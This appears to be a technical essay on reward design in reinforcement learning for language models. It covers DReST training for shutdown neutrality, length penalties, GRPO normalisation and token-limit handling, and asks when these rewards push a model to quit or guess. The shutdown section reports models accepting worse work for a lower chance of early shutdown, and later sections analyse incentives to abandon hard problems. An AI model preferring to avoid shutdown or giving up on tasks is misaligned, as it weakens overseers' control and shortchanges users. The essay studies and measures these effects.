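λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most the agent could collect in an episode of the length it chose, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often it has already chosen this length in the series, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

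Dividing by m gives the best episode of each length the same reward before the other factor applies. If the best short episode collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one a coin worth 4, both earn 1. The other factor depends on how a compares with (i − 1)/k, the number of times the agent would have chosen this length if it had spread its choices evenly. It lowers the reward for a length chosen more often than that and raises it for one chosen less often.

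With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first choice in the second episode multiplies the reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half and then collect as much as it can. Over 32 episodes this earns about 32.7 on average, compared with 15.9 for always choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy under DReST randomises evenly and does as well as possible at each length.

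Their experiments used a simple learning algorithm in a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins the agent collected, given the length it chose.

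| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A2C is another algorithm that uses a critic. The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful on the training grids but less useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random reduces overfitting.

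A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt describes a task and offers four options: a good or a bad result from a short run, and a good or a bad result from a long run. Before training, the probability of choosing a long run was 99.5% for Qwen and 78.9% for Llama. After training, it was close to 50% for both, and both models almost always chose the good result over the bad one.

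The researchers also tested whether the models would accept worse work in exchange for a better chance of running longer. In one example, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of being shut down early and scoring 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down later and scoring 9. It can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but both scores then fall by one point. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would accept. A neutral model would refuse, because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late. DReST reduced the average probability of accepting such offers from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama.

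In these tests, the models chose among lettered options and did not decide when to end real work. The researchers propose that companies extend the method to ordinary training by letting agents affect the length of an episode, for instance by emitting a stop token or asking for more time. That would be difficult with an outcome-only reward, because if a proof can't fit into a short episode, the best possible score at that length is 0 and the formula would divide by zero.

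*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that neutrality wastes opportunities. With coins worth 2 and 4, a perfectly neutral agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always takes the longer episode collects 4. If the larger coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would collect 51 on average. The loss grows without limit as the larger coin's value rises.

Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning, since an agent would have to prefer longer episodes to collect the most coins. They argue that neutral agents can still be useful in deployment, where the agents would treat the chance of shutdown at each moment as fixed and do the best work they could. But when an agent can choose how long its episode lasts, DReST rewards it for stopping early half the time, even when working longer would achieve more.

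## Length penalties

An outcome-only reward favours any extra work that raises the chance of success. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI reasoning model whose answers grew much longer during training. The longer answers scored better, but they made the model expensive to train and run. Many developers therefore add a length penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows with the number of tokens. Zhu and Li's *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists dozens of methods for shortening a model's reasoning, and length penalties are among the most common.

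A length penalty is the closest equivalent to a living penalty in language-model training. Whether it rewards a model for giving up depends mainly on whether it also applies to wrong answers.

### A charge on every answer

The simplest form subtracts a fixed amount c per token from every answer, right or wrong. An answer of ℓ tokens scores 1 − cℓ if it is correct and −cℓ if it is wrong. With no reward for quitting and no other penalty for failing, the break-even rule gives

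p* = cL,

where L is the number of tokens still to come. A charge of 0.00002 per token looks negligible, but over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 0.2. Quitting then beats committing to the full attempt whenever the chance of success is below 20%. At a 10% chance, going on is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, while a short surrender scores about 0.

The threshold falls as the model works, because the penalty for tokens it has already generated applies whether or not it continues. After 6,000 of the 10,000 tokens, the rest add a penalty of only 0.08, so p* is 8%. A problem that takes 500 tokens has a p* of 1% from the start. The same per-token penalty can therefore be harmless on an easy problem but make a hard one not worth attempting, since hard problems tend to need long solutions and have low chances of success.

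Some experiments do use penalties this large. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and compared several rewards. One of them deducted 0.3 × ℓ/8,192 from every answer, where 8,192 was the token limit on reasoning. An attempt that needs the whole limit then has a p* of 30%.

Some of the text that a length penalty removes is worthless. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied small models that had learned by imitating the long reasoning of larger ones. Their wrong answers were longer than their correct ones, often because the model was repeating itself. In one case it wrote "wait" 577 times and never gave an answer. At the ends of such loops, EOS was among the five most likely next tokens 87.5% of the time, but the model kept generating other tokens. Stopping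 there would lose little, because the attempt had almost no chance of succeeding. Training with a mild length penalty cut the number of tokens by about half, with little or no loss of accuracy.

### When every attempt fails

GRPO can magnify a tiny length penalty, as it did the small reward for correct formatting. If four attempts at a problem all fail, after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.00002 per token, the mean reward is −0.05.

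| Length | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.02 | +0.03 | +1.34 |
| 2,000 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.45 |
| 3,000 | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.45 |
| 4,000 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −1.34 |

The last column divides by the population standard deviation. The sample standard deviation gives ±1.16 and ±0.39 instead. Making the charge a thousand times smaller changes neither set of numbers, because the differences and the standard deviation shrink together. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which matters only if the charge is extremely small.)

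The length penalty provides the only training signal in this group of failed attempts, and it trains the model only to fail sooner. If the shortest attempt had given up after 50 tokens instead of working for 1,000, its advantage would have been +1.52, close to the +1.73 that a correct answer gets when it is the only success among four.

When even one attempt succeeds, the length penalty has little effect on the advantages. If the 4,000-token attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73, and the three failures would have had −0.53, −0.58 and −0.63, from shortest to longest. The pressure to fail quickly therefore comes mostly from problems that the model almost never solves.

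Lee and colleagues identify the same mechanism but overstate it when they argue that the advantages grow without limit as the failed attempts become more alike in length. By their own formula, the advantages in a group of two are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9. The division is a problem because it gives a difference of a few tokens the same weight as a difference of thousands.

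Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the model behind the coding agent in Cursor's code editor, gives much the same reason for leaving the division out. Cursor explains that when all the attempts in a group are equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation massively increases the weight of small differences in behaviour. The third column of the example shows the advantages without the division. They still favour failing sooner, but they are tiny compared with the +0.75 that the only success in a group of four would get without a length penalty.

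### Composer 2's concave penalty

Composer 2 also has a length penalty of its own, which covers more than tokens. Its input x is a weighted sum of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool-output tokens, tokens in the final message, tool calls and turns. The penalty is

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where k and q set the curvature. The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Cursor chose this shape because users notice each bit of extra effort more on a task that needs only a few tool calls than on one that may take hundreds. The aim was a model that is quick on easy requests and still thinks for a long time about hard ones.

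The penalty's shape also affects when quitting is the better choice. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, C(x) = 2(√(1 + x) − 1). If this is multiplied by 0.02, a long task with x = 99 incurs a total penalty of 0.36, and if failed attempts are penalized too, the threshold p* starts at 36%. By x = 48, the agent has incurred 0.24 and only 0.12 remains, so p* has fallen to 12%. Under a straight-line penalty with the same total, p* would be about 19% at that point. The concave penalty therefore gives an agent that is well into a long task less reason to quit, but it doesn't lower the threshold at the start for a task of that length.

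The formula penalizes failed attempts as well as successful ones. If it penalized only successful attempts, p* would be zero as long as success still scored above zero. Penalizing failures therefore affects quitting more than the curvature does.

Cursor reports that its length penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel, which saves turns without doing less work. A separate penalty applies when the model creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. This discourages one visible kind of quitting, although an agent could also avoid the penalty by never writing a to-do list.

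### Charging only correct answers

Another common form deducts γ per token from correct answers and gives wrong ones 0, whatever their length. In the break-even rule, R becomes 1 − γL, while w, e and c are all zero. As long as R is positive,

p* = 0 / (1 − γL) = 0,

so a surrender is never worth more than an attempt. At γ = 0.00002, R stays positive up to 50,000 tokens. Beyond that a correct answer scores less than a wrong one, and the model does better to give up however good its chances are.

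Developers can avoid this reversal by paying a bonus for brevity instead of deducting a charge for length. In one of the rewards that Lee and colleagues tested, a correct answer scores 1 + 0.3(1 − ℓ/8,192), which always lies between 1 and 1.3. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, use a step: a correct answer earns an extra 0.5 if it stays within a target length and nothing extra if it doesn't. (They treat a hard token limit as a special case of the same idea.)

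Penalising length only in correct answers removes the reward for giving up without an answer, but it can still reward a model for abandoning its reasoning and guessing. Suppose a model could guess now on a question with four options, or spend 10,000 more tokens to raise its chance of being right from 25% to 30%. With γ = 0.00002, the guess is worth 0.25 and the extra work is worth 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the model does better by guessing. An outcome-only reward would have favoured the extra work. In the break-even rule, e is 0.25 here, so the extra work would have to raise the chance of being right to p* = 0.25/0.8, or about 31%, to match the guess.

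Some penalties directly lower the reward for stopping early. L1-Exact, one of the methods Liu and colleagues compare, deducts an amount proportional to how far a response falls above or below a requested length. If the request is for 10,000 tokens, a model that gives up after 50 tokens loses about as much as one that writes 20,000, and giving up never earns more than continuing to the requested length.

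### Ranking attempts against each other

A fixed charge ignores how long the problem ought to take. Kimi Team instead compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

The shortest attempt has λ = 0.5 and the longest has λ = −0.5. A correct answer receives a length reward of λ, and a wrong answer receives λ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If all the attempts have the same length, the length reward is 0 for each of them. The length reward is multiplied by a weight α and added to the ordinary reward of 1 or 0.

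A wrong answer thus loses up to α/2 for being long, with no bonus for being short. Suppose a model is on course to write the longest answer in its group and has probability p of being correct. Its expected reward for continuing is p(1 − α/2) − (1 − p)α/2 = p − α/2. Giving up with a short answer earns 0, so p* is α/2. With α = 0.2, the model does better to quit when its chance of success is below 10%. If an attempt stays in the shorter half of the length range, it incurs no penalty for being wrong, so p* is zero.

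A surrender can also change the length penalties on other attempts in its group. If the attempts are 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens long, the midpoint between the shortest and longest is 6,000, and a wrong 6,000-token answer receives no penalty. Adding a 50-token surrender lowers the midpoint to 4,025, and the same wrong answer then receives a penalty of about 0.25α.

In the all-fail group above, the rule gives the two shorter attempts 0 and the others −0.17α and −0.5α. Kimi Team's training algorithm subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.17α, +0.17α, 0 and −0.33α, which are small when α is small. Standard GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be about +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63 for any α. Kimi Team also trained without the penalty at first and added it later, because it slowed learning in early experiments.

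### Scaling the penalty by difficulty

A length penalty that suits easy problems may be too harsh for hard ones. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. They measure a problem's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeed. When few attempts succeed and the correct solutions are long, a fixed penalty removes much of the reward for solving the problem. The same penalty may also be too weak to remove padding from answers to easy problems.

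Peng and colleagues' second objection concerns the group mean. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, and only correct answers are penalized, by 0.00002 per token. The rewards are 0.88, 0.80 and six zeros, and their mean is 0.21. Before any division, the two correct answers have advantages of +0.67 and +0.59. Without the penalty, both would have been +0.75. The penalty therefore lowers the shorter answer's advantage by 0.08, even though it is shorter than the average correct answer. Peng and colleagues say that the wrong answers have "diluted" the baseline, because they contribute nothing to its length term.

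The dilution matters less than they suggest for the choice between long and short solutions, because the gap between the two correct answers is 0.08 with or without it. The dilution instead changes how strongly training favours correct answers over incorrect ones.

Their remedy, dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), calculates separate advantages for accuracy and length and subtracts one from the other:

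A = A_accuracy − βA_length.

The length term is zero for every wrong answer. For a correct answer, the method measures how many standard deviations its length lies above or below the average for correct answers, and a sigmoid turns this into a score between 0 and 1. The method then subtracts the average score of the other correct answers and multiplies the result by the share of attempts that succeeded. In the example, the longer answer scores about 0.73 and the shorter one 0.27. The difference of 0.46, multiplied by 2/8, gives the longer answer a length term of about 0.12. With β = 0.2, this reduces its accuracy advantage of 0.86 by only 0.02. If no attempt succeeds, the length term is zero for all of them, so the model gets no training signal to fail sooner.

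Peng and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder set of 30.

| Version | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0% | 4,662 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Full DDCA | 86.2% | 3,248 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
| No scaling by difficulty | 86.3% | 3,044 | 21.9% | 8,992 |
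| Wrong answers kept in the baseline | 86.5% | 3,973 | 25.4% | 11,111 |

Scaling by difficulty did not change accuracy on the easier set but raised it by 4.6 percentage points on the harder one, which fits the argument about mismatch. The last row fits the argument about dilution less well. If wrong answers cause the method to over-penalise correct ones, keeping wrong answers in the baseline should have shortened responses more, but it shortened them less.

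*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also penalises only correct answers, and the penalty grows with the number of correct answers in the group. In a group of eight attempts, the penalty for a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average is about 0.07 if two attempts succeeded and 0.16 if all eight did.

Tan and colleagues point out that a length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. For example, wrong answers might score 0 and correct ones 1 minus 0.00002 per token. If six attempts are correct at 2,000 tokens, one is correct at 12,000 and one is wrong, the long solution scores 0.76 but the group mean is 0.815, so the update makes that solution less likely. They raise the advantage of any such answer to the smallest positive advantage in the group. They also cap the advantage of wrong answers at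 zero, so that a short wrong answer isn't reinforced merely because other attempts did worse.

Liu and colleagues adjust the target length instead of the size of the penalty. They sort problems into easy, medium and hard by the share of successful attempts, and regularly reset each group's target to the shortest length at which they expect at least one correct answer. A variant reduces the penalty for wrong answers that run past the target, to encourage the model to keep exploring. This variant scores a long wrong answer higher than a short one, the reverse of a living penalty.

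### Answers that collapse

Lee and colleagues show that applying a length penalty to every answer can sharply reduce accuracy as training continues. After 400 training steps, the model's answers on MATH-500 were 41% shorter, and accuracy had fallen only from 88.8% to 86.8%. By step 1,200, the average answer had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 561, and accuracy was 68.0%. On AIME 2025, the share of problems the model solved fell from 30% to zero.

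The paper attributes the collapse to the length penalty on wrong answers, but its evidence is weaker than it suggests. Three further runs used a bonus for short correct answers and a length term for wrong ones, with a weight of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. All three collapsed. According to the printed formula, however, the deduction is largest for the shortest wrong answers, so these runs would have favored longer wrong answers. The paper's analysis assumes the opposite. Unless the formula is a misprint, these runs don't support the explanation. One of two runs with no length term for wrong answers also collapsed, ending at 59.6% accuracy and 591 tokens.

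That second kind of collapse may come from problems where every attempt succeeds. On these, only the brevity bonus makes the rewards differ, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that difference, just as it does in an all-fail group. Consistent with this, *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) reports that training data that was too easy made the length of reasoning collapse quickly. It also found that shortening answers too fast hurt accuracy, since the model had no time to adjust its reasoning.

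*Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme collapse, in experiments that combined GRPO with several published length rewards. Under a reward that follows a cosine curve, with separate settings for correct and wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B stopped reasoning and just gave answers of about nine tokens. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 10.0%, compared with 28.8% under plain GRPO. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it still scored 25.8%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

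When the same study trained Llama with Kimi Team's reward, the average answer fell from 697 tokens to 98, and accuracy across five tests dropped from 15.9% to 13.3%. Kimi Team had used this reward to train a leading model of its time. The different outcome may come from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the timing of the penalty or the much weaker starting model, but the experiment can't show which.

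Most of the remedies make the length reward depend on success. Short-RL, an earlier method that Lee and colleagues discuss, found that training is more stable if only correct answers are penalized for length. Wang and colleagues train a second model to score how concise a solution is, and add that score only when the answer is correct. With this reward, Llama averaged 425 tokens and 16.4% accuracy. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, they added the score to all answers, and the outcome reward fell by 9.8%.

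Since training with correct-only rewards can also collapse, Lee and colleagues adjust the strength of the bonus during training. They raise it by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cut it by 5% when accuracy drops by two points or more. They also compare each answer's length with a moving average of the lengths of recent correct answers instead of the fixed limit. The resulting model kept 88.4% accuracy on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens per answer. They tested the method on only one small model.

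### Hard problems and easy ones

A model can shorten its answers by leaving out redundant steps on problems it would solve anyway, or by stopping before it solves problems that need long solutions. Comparing results on easier and harder tests shows roughly which is happening. GSM8K, in the first two rows, consists of school maths problems.

| Training | Easier set: change in tokens | Easier set: accuracy | AIME: change in tokens | AIME: accuracy |
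|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, linear penalty, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | −75% (GSM8K) | 81.2% → 76.1% | −16% | 21.9% → 23.3% |
| Peng and colleagues, linear penalty, DeepScaleR 1.5B | −87% (GSM8K) | 86.9% → 77.2% | −22% | 31.1% → 27.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, penalty on correct answers relative to the group, 1.5B | −77% (MATH-500) | 83.9% → 78.1% | −65% | 28.9% → 28.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, same penalty, 7B | −81% (MATH-500) | 92.6% → 89.4% | −68% | 53.1% → 48.1% |
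| Lee and colleagues, bonus for correct answers only, run that did not collapse | −59% (MATH-500) | 88.8% → 84.4% | −38% | 30.0% → 10.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, charge on every answer | −90% (MATH-500) | 88.8% → 68.0% | −86% | 30.0% → 0.0% |

The models shortened their answers to easy problems too much, rather than giving up on hard ones. In every row, the model cut a larger share of its tokens on the easier set, and in the first three rows it also lost more accuracy there. DeepScaleR's answers to school maths problems shrank to 224 tokens on average, and its accuracy on them fell by nearly ten percentage points. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern during training, when rewards based on group comparisons led to overly short answers, particularly on simple questions.

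Other results do show a loss concentrated on hard problems. The model that Lee and colleagues trained with the correct-only bonus kept most of its accuracy on MATH-500 but solved three AIME problems instead of nine. Even their more careful method lost 3.8 points on the hardest fifth of MATH-500's difficulty scale and nothing on the easiest. For Tan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the penalised version scored higher than plain GRPO on the two easier tests but more than two points lower on both AIME tests.

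Lower accuracy on hard problems doesn't prove that a model has given up on them. It may have made the same effort with fewer checks, or settled on a wrong approach sooner. The run that solved three AIME problems still averaged 8,191 tokens per AIME answer, which doesn't look like giving up. The run with a length penalty on every answer comes closest to giving up, since it averaged 1,810 tokens on AIME and solved none of the problems. But its answers to easier problems shrank by an even larger percentage, so it had largely stopped reasoning at length rather than giving up on hard problems in particular.

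None of these experiments measures giving up directly. They report accuracy and average length, which don't show whether further work would have succeeded. Zhu and Li's "overthinking score" for agents comes closer because it takes account of premature disengagement, but it combines this with two other faults in a single number. A better test would be to make the trained model continue past the point where it stops and count how often it then solves the problem. This could be done with a technique described by Zhang and colleagues, which blocks the token that closes the reasoning and adds the word "Wait".

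Such a test would also need a comparison run without the penalty, because answers can shorten for other reasons. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that many studies train with a shorter token limit than the model normally has, which may itself shorten answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model trained under the same limit and rewarded only for accuracy and format shortened its answers on MATH-500 by 26%.

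## Token limits and answers that are cut off

A token limit can shorten answers without any length penalty, because an attempt that reaches the limit usually ends before it gives an answer. The developer can score such an attempt zero, like any wrong answer, score it below a wrong answer, or leave it out of the update. The developer can also reduce the reward gradually as attempts near the limit. The same options apply when an agent reaches a limit on turns.

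### The EOS trick

The problem is older than reasoning models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced an OpenAI project from 2020 that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model had learned to score a summary only at its EOS token, so a summary without one had no meaningful score. The remedy, which the paper calls the "EOS trick", was to give every such summary a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged summaries that ran past the limit of 53 tokens.

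Giving a fixed low score to summaries that reach the token limit without EOS encourages a model to finish in time. It favors stopping early only if an unfinished summary that ends in EOS scores higher than the expected score for continuing. Suppose a model close to the limit has a 70% chance of completing a summary worth 2 and a 30% chance of running over, which scores −1. The expected score for continuing is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1, so ending mid-sentence with EOS is better only if the reward model scores the fragment above 1.1. If running over scored −10 instead, the expected score for continuing would be −1.6, and a fragment that scored −1 would be the better choice.

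A mild penalty for running past the limit can instead favour never finishing. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a finished summary scored −3.4, whereas running past the limit would have scored −1. A fixed score of −10 would remove this incentive but make it more attractive to submit a fragment.

A model can also run to the token limit for reasons unrelated to its reward. Many developers also use EOS as the padding token. Huang and colleagues warn that the software then ignores EOS during supervised training before reinforcement learning, so the model doesn't learn to end a summary.

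### Scoring truncation below a wrong answer

The same comparison works for maths and coding problems. Let a correct answer score 1, a wrong answer f and a truncated answer z. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and t the chance that it hits the limit. A surrender normally scores f, because the grader treats it as a wrong answer. Going on is worth p + (1 − p − t)f + tz, so quitting pays when

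t(f − z) > p(1 − f).

Quitting never gives a higher expected reward than continuing if truncated and wrong answers both score 0, because the left side is then zero however low the token limit is. If truncated answers score −1 and wrong ones 0, quitting gives a higher expected reward whenever t is greater than p, as it did under the *Ring-Zero* reward.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces the sudden drop at the limit with a slope. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing for length. Between there and the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, an answer of ℓ tokens loses

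(ℓ − 16,384) / 4,096.

*DAPO* reduces the reward for overly long answers, a deduction it calls soft overlong punishment. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 and a wrong one −1.5. An answer that reaches the limit without finishing scores −2.

Within those last 4,096 tokens, the deduction is a living penalty of about 0.00024 per token, twelve times the 0.00002 used in the length-penalty examples above. A model that has just entered this stretch and needs x more tokens breaks even at a success rate of x/8,192. It does better to quit if its chance of success is below 25% when it needs 2,048 more tokens, or below 50% when it needs all 4,096. A quick guess would do better than quitting, since it might be right. Before this stretch, the model has no reason to quit, because it can work up to 16,384 tokens without any deduction and decide then.

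### Leaving truncated answers out of the update

A low score for truncation also penalises sound reasoning that only needed more tokens. *DAPO* therefore first tried overlong filtering, which removes truncated attempts from the loss so that the model learns nothing from them.

With this filtering, an attempt that runs to the token limit avoids a negative score. In the earlier group of four attempts, the wrong answer, the attempt that gave up and the attempt cut off at the limit all had an advantage of −0.5. Filtering removes only the cut-off attempt from the update. On a hard problem that the model occasionally solves, training therefore discourages giving up but not running to the limit.

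The effect can dominate a training run if the critic ignores truncated attempts as well. *EasyPPO* (2026) explains that such a critic estimates the chance of success among attempts that finish, not among all attempts. The updates push up the success rate among finished attempts. Suppose a model finishes 100 attempts at a problem and gets 40 right. If 50 of the wrong attempts ran to the limit instead, the model would still solve the problem 40 times, but its success rate among finished attempts would rise from 40% to 80%.

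The paper's experiments fit that account. When the researchers filtered truncated attempts out of both the policy's training and the critic's, the reward of finished attempts improved, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. The most stable version filtered them only from the policy's training. In the example with 50 truncated attempts, keeping them in the critic's training lowers its estimate from 0.8 to 0.4, which raises the average advantage of a finished attempt from zero to +0.4. A wrong answer still has a negative advantage, though, while a truncated one doesn't. With no filter, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

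### Mixed results from masking

Answers also grew longer in other experiments that left out, or masked, truncated attempts. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, varied the masking rate. Higher rates made answers lengthen faster and settle closer to the limit, and a rate of 30% produced growth about as fast as full masking. Under full masking, performance rose quickly and then declined. *VL Norm* (2025) tested *DAPO*'s two remedies on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, and found that neither improved performance. Filtering gave the longest answers, which the paper attributes to the lack of a penalty for overlong ones. Soft punishment gave the shortest answers and seemed to limit the model's exploration.

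Other results are more favourable. *DAPO* reports that filtering raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%, and that adding soft punishment later raised it from 38% to 41%. Each technique was added on top of the previous ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

The tightness of the limit may explain much of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) raised the limit in stages and found that filtering helped at 8,000 tokens but hurt at 32,000, where the model trained without it wrote shorter answers and still scored higher. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found substantial benefits at 8,000 tokens and limited ones on longer reasoning. A tight limit cuts off many attempts that were going well, and penalising them discourages good reasoning. Attempts that reach a generous limit have more often gone wrong, and filtering removes a penalty that would discourage such attempts.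 The pattern isn't certain, since *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* notes that an earlier project, Skywork-OR1, found no clear benefit at 8,000 tokens.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* reports that endless repetition made up a growing share of truncated answers during ordinary training, and that filtering reduced this share. This seems to contradict the idea that filtering makes running on more attractive to the model, which might be expected to increase repetition. But the share can also fall because a larger number of sensible answers reach the limit, so the result doesn't show that the model ended its hopeless attempts more often.

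Masking can also remove too much data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a large fraction of attempts needed more tokens than the limit allowed. Masking them discarded most of the batch and left too few attempts in each group for their rewards to differ, so the advantages vanished and the reward stopped improving. Raising the limit solved the problem. Cursor decided against masking when it trained Composer 2. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* instead masks an overlong answer only if it is not already incorrect and doesn't repeat itself. This finished with better performance than masking all overlong answers or none, as one would expect if letting overlong answers avoid a penalty is harmful mainly when those answers are bad.

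### Shortening answers with the limit alone

Some developers set a tight token limit on purpose. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 to a correct answer that arrives within the limit and 0 to everything else. Wrong, truncated and abandoned attempts all score 0, so quitting never earns more than continuing. But the limit does change the chance of success. A method that needs 6,000 tokens earns nothing under a limit of 4,000, so the model is rewarded only if it finds a shorter one. If no shorter method exists, quitting and continuing both score 0.

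Hou and colleagues trained three models in successive rounds, with limits of 4,000, then 3,000, then 2,000 tokens. After each round, they considered only the versions whose accuracy on older AIME problems had fallen by no more than a tenth, and kept the one with the shortest answers. The averages below cover four maths tests.

| Model | Average tokens | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
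| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% | 29.4% → 27.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% | 40.3% → 36.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% | 78.8% → 72.5% |

Every model lost the most accuracy on AIME, the hardest test. Part of this loss comes from the selection rule, which deliberately trades some accuracy for shorter answers. Tightening the token limit gradually helped DeepScaleR, which averaged 61.7% when it instead trained at 2,000 tokens from the start. Gradual tightening did not similarly help QwQ-32B.

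Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *DLER* that such losses come from the training algorithm, not the limit. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, whose answers to AIME problems averaged 13,241 tokens, with the same reward and a limit of 4,000 tokens. Under standard GRPO, accuracy kept falling as answers shortened. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group improved accuracy by about three percentage points at a similar length.

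At the start of training, all 16 attempts scored zero on nearly half the prompts, mainly because they ran past the limit. The model could learn nothing from those prompts, so it learned from problems it could already solve with short answers. Later, all 16 attempts succeeded on close to 40% of the prompts. Average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

Within the limit, the reward depended only on the outcome, so it did not favour stopping in that case. Liu and colleagues think that the model overfitted to easy prompts. The effect must have been indirect, though, because when every attempt at a prompt succeeds, the advantages are zero, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation leaves them at zero. Such prompts take up places in the batch, leaving fewer problems where longer work determines whether an attempt succeeds.

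The solution was dynamic sampling, a technique from *DAPO* that discards prompts on which all attempts fail or all succeed and draws new ones until the batch is full. Answers then shortened quickly at first but gradually grew again to use more of the token limit. The reward function was the same with and without dynamic sampling, so the model's early stopping came from the mix of problems that drove the updates.

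The finished model averaged 2,405 tokens across five tests, down from 7,747, and was slightly more accurate on all of them. On AIME problems, its wrong answers shrank from 736 reasoning steps to 131, and its correct ones from 245 to 108. Its accuracy on these problems stayed at about 55%, so the extra steps had probably led to few additional correct answers.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) truncates only unusually long answers, and only when every attempt in the group is correct. This creates a difference in reward within a group that would otherwise have none under GRPO. The method never truncates answers to problems that the model sometimes fails, so it gives the model no direct incentive to give up on hard ones.

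### Putting the budget in the prompt

A model can learn to plan for a token limit if the prompt states it; otherwise, it can learn only a general habit of brevity. ThinkPrune states the limit in its training prompts. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) also varies the requested length from prompt to prompt and rewards the model for accuracy and for keeping to that length, so the same model can give short or long answers on request.

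The range of budgets still matters. L1 was trained with budgets from 100 to 4,000 tokens. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reuses L1's rewards with five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, which gives the model practice with much longer reasoning. The model trains for about 300 steps with a reward for matching the requested length, then for about 100 with a version that treats the request as a maximum and encourages shorter answers where possible.

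### Giving the model more room

Models trained under a tight token limit still exceed it when tested with a looser one. Hou and colleagues trained QwQ-32B with a limit of 2,000 tokens in the final round, then tested it with a limit of 32,768. Its answers to AIME problems averaged 7,631 tokens, down from 13,822 before training, and it solved fewer of the problems. The researchers' conclusion that the training does not harm deep thinking is therefore too strong.

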